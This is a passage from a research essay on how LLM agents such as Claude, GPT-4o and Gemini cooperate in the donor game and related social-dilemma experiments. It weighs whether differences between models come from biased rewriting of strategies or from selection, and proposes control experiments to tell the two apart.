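Against such an opponent, cooperating therefore scores better than defecting when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Gemini's behaviour followed these incentives. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, and its players had died out by the third of five phases.

Gemini's cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 85% depending on the length of the game, so a model's disposition is better described by how it responds to circumstances than by a single rate. GPT-4o may likewise have given little in the donor game because of that game's incentives, not because it is generally reluctant to cooperate.

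Models that cooperate about equally often can still respond differently to a defection. In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models, and all three cooperated in 92% to 96% of moves. But after a round in which they cooperated and their opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Such differences are hard to see while everyone cooperates, but they can determine what happens after someone defects.

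OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, whereas Google's cooperated more in the donor game. The tournaments used small models, though, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main condition only once.

### Games that depend on reputation

More recent experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the original donor game, but donors could only help or refuse. In one condition, donors knew nothing about their partner's past, so a self-interested agent had no reason to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, although it comes from the same company and period as the model that donated least in the original game.

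Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and found that those trained to reason step by step tended to help when a good reputation would benefit them and to refuse when it would not. Ordinary chat models often helped even when helping was against their interest. Newer models that reason more might therefore react more strongly to the rules of a donor game than the models of 2024 did.

Zhu and colleagues also object that cooperation was not a rational outcome in the original donor game, because the game had a fixed number of rounds. If players know which round is last, they have no reason to donate in that round, so they also have no reason to donate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This argument does not strictly apply to Vallinder and Hughes's agents, who did not know how long the game would last.

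In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games. When they played each game only once, the newer models almost always defected, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth.

One version of *CoopEval* closely resembles the donor game. All the players used the same model, partners changed every round, and each player saw what its partner had recently done and to whom. On a scale where 0 means the payoff if nobody cooperates and 1 the payoff if everybody does, the models scored as follows:

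| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.09 |

The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.16, so the order of the top four means little. But GPT-4o, one of the three donor-game models, was not the least cooperative here and scored about the same as a newer Claude. Average scores also rose from 0.23 to 0.32 when the record showed players only their partner's own actions, whereas in the donor game a shorter record had weakened the growth of cooperation among Claude agents.

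A model's generosity towards a stingy player may depend on how it judges people who refuse to help. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgements with 43,200 short scenarios and 21 models. In each scenario, a donor helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and the model rated the donor as good or bad.

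Nearly all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about how to judge donors whose recipients had a bad reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly judged donors by whether they had helped, whoever the recipient was, which amounts to image scoring. Llama 3.3 70B approved of donors who refused to help people with a bad reputation and disapproved of those who helped them.

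In the researchers' simulations, when everyone agreed on who had a good reputation, a norm like Llama's led to cooperation about 96% of the time, compared with about 51% for image scoring. When each person kept a private opinion of the others, cooperation almost disappeared under Llama's norm but held up better under Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

Hughes had the impression that Claude agents in the donor game treated justified and selfish refusals alike, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements fit that. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model from the one in the donor game, and judging a donor is not the same as deciding what to give. A norm also may not carry over between a company's models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements differed greatly from Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Extra instructions changed the norms too. The models that the researchers asked to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation moved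 towards image scoring.

### Populations of 512

In larger groups, unlike in two-player games, nobody can reward or punish one particular player. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies generated by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, they collected 512 strategies from each model when it was told to put its own interests first, and another 512 when it was told to put the group's first.

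In the public goods game, each player can contribute one point. The game doubles the total and divides it equally among all members. A contributor gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of 4 but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the temptation to contribute nothing grows with group size. In the second game, a group has to reach a minimum number of contributors to avoid a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that can run out.

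The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user compared payoffs with one other user and might copy that person's choices. The chance of copying was 50% if both had done equally well and at most 73% if the other had done better. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
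|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In all three games, copying successful users led to mostly selfish populations and low welfare when groups were large, and to higher welfare when groups were small. In the public goods and shared-resource games, group-minded users also remained common in small groups, probably because some groups happened to consist entirely of them and earned enough to attract imitators.

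GPT-5.4 Mini, the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's models, supplied the most successful selfish strategies here. In groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with its selfish strategies in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game. In the shared-resource game, Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies were the most common, at 38%. The researchers had asked for selfish strategies, so these results aren't evidence that GPT-5.4 Mini is selfish. They show that a model's cooperative tendency in one game does little to predict what happens when users can choose its attitude and copy whoever earns most.

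### Societies that revise their own norms

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents could change their norms during the run, which brings the experiment closer to the donor game. They harvested fish from a shared lake without knowing the formula for their payoffs, but they could see how some of the others were doing. Each round, they proposed a norm in words and voted on the proposals. The researchers compared seven models, starting the agents with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture.

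When the fish multiplied quickly, differences between models accounted for 28% of the variation in how long societies survived, while the starting norms accounted for only 2%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 societies typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting norms, while DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o agents hardly changed their harvest targets, whereas DeepSeek-R1 agents adjusted theirs quickly and raised them cautiously near the end. When the fish multiplied slowly, differences between models accounted for only 6% of the variation, and the effect of the starting norms depended on the model.

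The starting point had a weak effect and the model a stronger one, as one would expect if agents revised their norms towards whatever their model tends to write. But the agents also saw who was doing well, and no newcomers replaced them, so the experiment can't separate that tendency from the influence of success. It also doesn't support the donor-game ranking, since Gupta and colleagues describe both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as conservative or altruistic.

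### How much depends on the wording

All these comparisons depend on how researchers phrase the instructions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff. They presented this description as prose, a list or a table. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's by only 1 point.

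Giving every model the same prompt, as Vallinder and Hughes did, therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A prompt may bring out cooperation in one model and suppress it in another, and a different prompt could change how the models rank.

The names of the moves can also affect whether models cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost 100% of the time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an irregular mixture of the two. In that experiment, the word "Cooperate" seems to have influenced the models more than the payoffs did. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that several models kept cooperating when the moves were called blue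 and yellow.

Some differences between models persist when a game is reworded. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers rewrote a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its points in both versions. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more in the community version but remained much less cooperative than Llama, although the researchers ran that version only once.

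*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged, made some models cooperate more and others less. In the donor game, agents in the richest societies handled hundreds or thousands of units, while agents in the poorest handled only a few. Some of the difference in generosity between these societies may therefore have been a reaction to the size of the numbers in the prompt.

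## Whether convergence to the prior explains the divergence

A model's generosity varies with the game and the wording, but all the societies in the donor game had the same rules and prompts, so each model's disposition under those prompts could still explain the gap. The strongest version of this explanation is that newcomers rewrite the advice they read, and each rewrite moves it a little towards what the model would have written without it. After several generations, little of the founders' advice is left, and the society gives about as much as its model is disposed to give. On this account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was disposed to give a lot and GPT-4o very little, and the scores had little effect.

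Experiments on other kinds of text partly support this. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model keeps revising a draft, the text quickly approaches a form the model tends to produce, after which only details such as punctuation change. In *Mutation Without Variation*, seven models each rewrote a short program 300 times without any selection. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Models that repeated themselves under one prompt generally did so under the other three, which suggests a lasting difference between models. However, the study ran only one chain per model and prompt, and counting different programs doesn't show whether a model's changes would favour generosity.

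### Why the theorem predicts no trend

Agents in the first generation wrote their strategies from the rules alone, because they had no advice to read yet. If those strategies were draws from the model's prior, the chain started at the prior, and the proof shows that a chain at the prior stays there. Strategies in the tenth generation should then have been as generous as those in the first, averaged over many runs.

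The strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print do not fit this. All three first-generation Claude strategies open with a gift of 40%, and the three from the tenth generation open with 62%, 55% and 60%. Two of GPT-4o's first-generation strategies open with 20%, and the third opens with an unspecified small share. Its tenth-generation strategies open with 6%, 1% and 6%. An opening gift doesn't depend on what other players have done, so the written norms themselves changed. The examples are few, but they match the rising average for Claude and the decline in all five GPT-4o runs.

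In these examples, the two models' opening gifts were about 20 percentage points apart in the first generation and about 55 points apart in the tenth. More than a third of the final gap therefore existed before any agent had inherited anything, so that part reflects the models' dispositions and not transmission. The gap then widened by about 35 points, which should not happen if the theorem is taken strictly.

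The explanation can still hold in a weaker form, as a mutation bias, in either of two cases. First, later generations had a different prompt, which gave newcomers the best performers' advice and instructed them to modify it. Since a prior depends on the prompt, the chain may have been converging to a different prior from the one it started at. Second, the models may not sample from their posterior. Learners that always pick the most likely norm, or that treat six pieces of advice as evidence of one shared norm, can move away from the prior even if they start there.

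### Six advisers, visible scores and ten generations

All the agents in a run use the same model, so the donor game roughly meets the theorem's condition of a shared prior, but it departs from the other conditions in several ways.

In the theorem, a learner has to infer the norm from its teacher's behaviour alone, whereas a newcomer in the donor game reads the norm and could copy it word for word. If every newcomer did so, fidelity would be 1 and the prior would have no influence. Models tend to keep what they inherit. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, when a note by GPT-6.1 Sol contained a wrong statement, the next note repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time. The prior could therefore influence the donor game mainly because the prompt told newcomers to modify the advice.

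The wording of such an instruction can make a large difference. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was run for 30 chains under each of four instructions. It produced fewer than two program structures per chain on average when asked for "a small mutation", but about 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". If wording also affects the direction of the changes, the outcome of a donor-game run depends partly on the word "modify" in its instruction.

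Newcomers also have six advisers instead of one teacher, and having several teachers strengthened the majority in Smith's simulations. All six newcomers read the same advice, so one unusual adviser can influence half the society at once.

The theorem does not account for success, but success affects the donor game in two ways. Newcomers read only the strategies of the six richest agents, and the prompt shows how much each strategy earned, so newcomers can give the most weight to the one that earned the most. This selection can keep a society away from the prior, and how far depends on how faithfully newcomers copy strategies. But newcomers never see the strategies of the six agents that dropped out, which makes it harder to tell what the survivors did right.

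Even without selection, ten generations may be too few. Half of the agents in each generation are survivors who keep their strategies unchanged. If survival were random, a strategy in the tenth generation would on average have gone through only four or five rewritings since the founders. The proof's generous and stingy norms show how much this slows convergence. Suppose that each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen survivor. Where the second eigenvalue would be λ if everyone were new, it is (1 + λ) / 2 if half of the agents stay:

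| Gifts each newcomer sees | λ | Starting difference left in generation ten, all agents new | Starting difference left in generation ten, half new | Generations until 5% is left, half new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | under 1% | 2% | about 7 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 2% | 16% | about 15 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 13% | 38% | about 28 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 61% | 78% | about 109 |

Nobody has measured which row best describes the donor game. In six of the nine tasks in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, GPT-4's chains needed at least five steps to settle. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* estimates that its chains of retrained models complete 95% of their convergence by generation 17. With a filter that keeps the better text, they converge half as fast. If biased rewriting made the donor-game societies diverge, they may still have been changing when the runs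 ended.

### Generous starts, punishment and biased rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes considered three explanations for why giving grew among Claude agents. For each model, they looked for signs of each explanation only in the run that ended with the most resources.

Claude agents started out much more generous than GPT-4o agents but not much more generous than Gemini agents, so a generous start that carried through every later round can't explain why Claude's societies became richer than Gemini's. A constant level of giving, however high, also wouldn't make each generation richer than the last.

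Claude's strategies might also have been better at punishing free riders by giving them less, so that generous agents survived more often. Selection favoured generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. Even if generosity had no effect on survival, selection would favour the more generous agents in at least six of nine rounds about a quarter of the time. Picking the richest run makes such a result more likely, because runs in which generous agents happen to survive tend to end up rich. In the GPT-4o run, selection may have favoured stingy agents, which would help explain the decline without any bias in rewriting.

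The evidence for biased rewriting is that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors from the previous generation, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. This evidence is anecdotal, but stronger than it looks. When selection favours generous agents, survivors are more generous than their generation as a whole, so newcomers with typical strategies should give less than the survivors, but Claude's often gave more. GPT-4o's survivors were mostly the stingier half of their generation, so newcomers with typical strategies should have given more than the survivors, but GPT-4o's often gave less.

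This still doesn't show that the models' priors were responsible, because newcomers could see the scores. A newcomer who noticed that the most generous adviser was also the richest might decide to give even more. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder pointed out that cultural mutations, unlike genetic ones, need not be random, because people trying to improve something usually have an idea in mind.

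Either mechanism could explain the growth in Claude's best run with very small differences in how much agents gave. If the reported 4.35% is a relative change and survival was random, newcomers needed to give about 8.7% more than the survivors they learned from, for example 54% instead of 50%. If newcomers copied survivors faithfully, selection could have produced the same growth with survivors who gave 52% and dropouts who gave 48%. Differences this small are hard to detect among twelve agents.

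In the short conference version of their paper, Vallinder and Hughes attribute the divergence to generous starts and the survival of generous agents, and leave out biased rewriting. The runs don't justify choosing those two causes over biased rewriting.

### A threshold in the first generation

Agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation of the two Claude runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold because these ranges don't overlap.

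A threshold in initial generosity would be evidence against a steady pull towards one resting point, because under such a pull, runs that start three points apart should end up about equally generous. Something would have to magnify small differences between runs. For example, generosity might benefit an agent only if enough others are generous, or newcomers might follow the majority of their advisers.

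Five runs are too few to establish this. Two of the five failed, and the chance that those two would have the lowest starts by coincidence is one in ten. Vallinder and Hughes plotted ten more Claude runs with the same settings but don't give the first-generation averages. If, for example, six of the fifteen runs had failed and those six had the lowest starts, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 5,005.

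Runs can also grow apart without a threshold. Each first-generation average covers twelve independently written strategies, so first generations resemble one another. Later strategies descend from a few survivors, and newcomers all read the same advice, so the members of each society become more alike while societies drift apart by chance. A better test would start many Claude societies with strategies that give 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%. If there is a threshold, the success rate should jump somewhere in this range, whereas with a steady pull the starting level should matter little.

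Even a real threshold would explain only part of the gap between models. Gemini agents started out nearly as generous as Claude agents, yet no Gemini society came close to the wealth of the successful Claude societies. The Gemini societies must also have developed differently from these Claude societies after the first generation.

### A neutral control in an arithmetic market

Vallinder and Hughes did not run a neutral control. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note that mutation bias might explain the donor-game results. They ran a neutral control themselves, but on a different task.

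Each society had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, who solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. A typical problem was to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another. The agents differed only in their instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, wrong answers cost 500 units. In another, agents paid one unit for each token they wrote.

Agents that went bankrupt left the market. To replace each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the instructions of an agent drawn from the five most profitable. The request was to vary the text and didn't mention the market. Agents never learned the payment rules or saw their scores, so none of them could plan for success. In the neutral control, two random agents left in each round, and their replacements descended from random members of the society. Ten runs of each version gave these averages:

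| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Brevity pays | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral control, which was statistically significant before correcting for the paper's twelve tests but not after. The correction reduces false positives, but a result that fails it isn't necessarily due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may well have a mutation bias towards instructions that make agents work more carefully, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

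The evidence for selection is stronger. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral control when the market rewarded accuracy, and significantly lower when it rewarded brevity. In the brevity market, selection apparently overcame a mutation bias in the opposite direction. The surviving instructions told agents to be silent and show no reasoning, and accuracy collapsed even though the market did not reward inaccuracy.

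In the market for accuracy, selection and mutation bias worked in the same direction. Judging by the neutral control, about half of the 57-point rise might have happened without selection. The true share is probably smaller, because this market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral control, so rewriting had fewer chances to change anything.

Drift was strong too. In the neutral control, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived 25 rounds. When brevity was rewarded, an average of 1.3 survived, and in eight of the ten runs the whole final population descended from one founder. A donor-game society has just 12 founders and replaces half of its members at a time, so chance could easily have determined which early strategies had descendants.

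Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that a neutral control is feasible and can change how researchers interpret a result. The experiment can't show how much selection mattered in the donor game, where agents knew the rules and the value of generosity depended on the other players.

Nor can an experiment with one model explain a difference between two. Let X be a model's average giving in the tenth generation of the normal game, and N its average with random survivors and hidden scores. The gap between models A and B then has two parts:

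X_A − X_B = (N_A − N_B) + [(X_A − N_A) − (X_B − N_B)]

N_A − N_B is the gap that would exist without selection. The term in square brackets is the difference in how much selection changes each model's giving. Suppose A gives 70% in the normal game and 60% without selection, while B gives 10% and 15%. Of the 60-point gap, 45 points would exist without selection, and selection would add the other 15. An experiment with one model provides only one X and one N. Another model might respond to selection in the same way but rewrite differently, or rewrite in the same way but respond differently to selection.

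### Tests that would separate rewriting from selection

Choosing the donor game's survivors at random would be the most direct test. Researchers would also have to hide the scores, or success could still influence what newcomers write. Testing random and score-based survival, each with visible and hidden scores, would show the effect of each change separately. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, because new wording might change the prior. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this test, because in its model mutation bias alone determines the long-run behaviour of players who don't respond to payoffs. At the original prices, twenty runs for each of the three models would have cost about $344.

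Researchers could also start one model's society with the final strategies from another's. If rewriting caused the gap, a GPT-4o society that started with Claude's strategies would become stingier until it resembled any other GPT-4o society. If a threshold mattered more, it could stay generous. Models can use each other's advice. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 exchanged rules they had stored while working. Each then solved about 31% of the tasks that only the other had solved before, though the figure for Claude rests on only seven tasks.

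A related test would add a few agents running one model to an established society running another. Vallinder had not tried adding GPT-4o agents to a cooperative Claude society, but told The Cognitive Revolution that they would probably lower the average slightly and do badly themselves, because the Claude agents would give them little. If so, selection would remove the GPT-4o agents' strategies even if new GPT-4o agents kept writing stingy ones.

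In the original runs, the same model wrote the strategies and decided every gift. A test with two models could have each one play strategies written by itself and by the other. If the models diverged because of how they rewrite strategies, the amount given should depend mainly on which model wrote the strategy. If they diverged because of how they carry out a strategy, such as how much they give when it calls for a "moderate" gift, the amount should depend mainly on which model is playing.

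Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, separated these roles in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four Chinese models wrote strategies, and GPT-5.4 Mini turned all of them into programs. From an even start, the share of populations that ended up aggressive still ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since the same model wrote all the programs, the difference must have come from the written strategies. But the conversion also mattered. Cooperative players were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt when GPT-5.4 Mini converted the strategies, and in 9 of 12 when another model converted a sample of them.

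Models should be able to follow strategies written by a different model. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), nine models from the Llama and Qwen families applied written explanations of 52 concepts. They did almost equally well whether the explanation came from their own family or the other.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest measuring mutation bias by comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. In a normal run, an agent may give a lot only because it meets generous partners. If every strategy faces the same scripted partners, differences in giving come from the strategies. Researchers could show newcomers advice to give 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and measure how much more or less generous the new strategies are than the advice, without running a whole society. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses scripted partners in another group game, and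 also mixes pairs of models in every proportion.

Longer runs would show whether societies on the same model eventually become alike. The two accounts make different predictions for each test:

| Test | If biased rewriting caused the gap | If selection caused the gap | What the end state would reveal about the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survivors, hidden scores | The gap grows as before | The gap stays near its first-generation size | What the model tends to write under this prompt, if the start no longer matters |
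| Another model's final strategies as a start | Giving returns to the model's usual level | Giving can stay near the inherited level | Little, since payoffs and perhaps the start still affect it |
| One model writes, another plays | Giving depends mainly on the writer | Giving depends largely on how players treat stingy partners | Something about the writer's prior, if changing the player makes little difference |
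| Fixed background population | Newcomers depart from the advice in directions that differ between models | Newcomers match the advice on average | The direction of rewriting, from which researchers could estimate where a neutral chain would settle |
| Longer runs | Runs on one model settle into the same range | Runs can stay on opposite sides of a threshold | Only the combined effect of the prior and selection |

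Selection and differing priors could well both contribute to the divergence, since selection can magnify a modest difference between priors. If so, choosing survivors at random would greatly shrink the gap between models but not eliminate it.

### What an end state reveals about a prior

A society's final level of giving directly reflects its model's prior only if there is no selection, the starting point no longer affects the outcome, and the model samples from its posterior. The original runs did use selection, and they may well have failed the other two conditions too. Opening gifts of 1% or 6% in the tenth generation therefore don't show that GPT-4o was disposed to give that little.

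Without selection, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rewriting seems to have made agents more accurate. Someone who saw only the final accuracy of 10% in Pilgrim and colleagues' market for brevity might be misled into concluding that the model tends to write instructions for careless agents.

A cooperative end state is also weak evidence that cooperation had the higher payoff. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* shows that a strong enough mutation bias towards either cooperation or defection can keep players choosing that strategy most of the time, even when the other has the higher payoff.

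Two societies that give equally may have different kinds of norms. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that populations can behave identically but differ in stability, so it also studies what agents expect others to do and what they think others ought to do. In the donor game, agents might give because they expect stingy players to lose out, or only because their strategy specifies giving a high percentage. A few stingy newcomers would probably weaken the norm more in the second case.

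The simplest evidence of what a model is disposed to write is its first generation of strategies, which involves neither transmission nor selection. The five runs of each model already contain 60 of these strategies, and researchers could collect hundreds more without playing the game. A neutral chain would then be a useful check. If its strategies stayed at the level of the first generation, the model would be behaving as the theorem predicts. If they moved steadily away, the model would be writing one kind of strategy from scratch and drifting towards another when revising, and neither kind could count as its prior without further argument.
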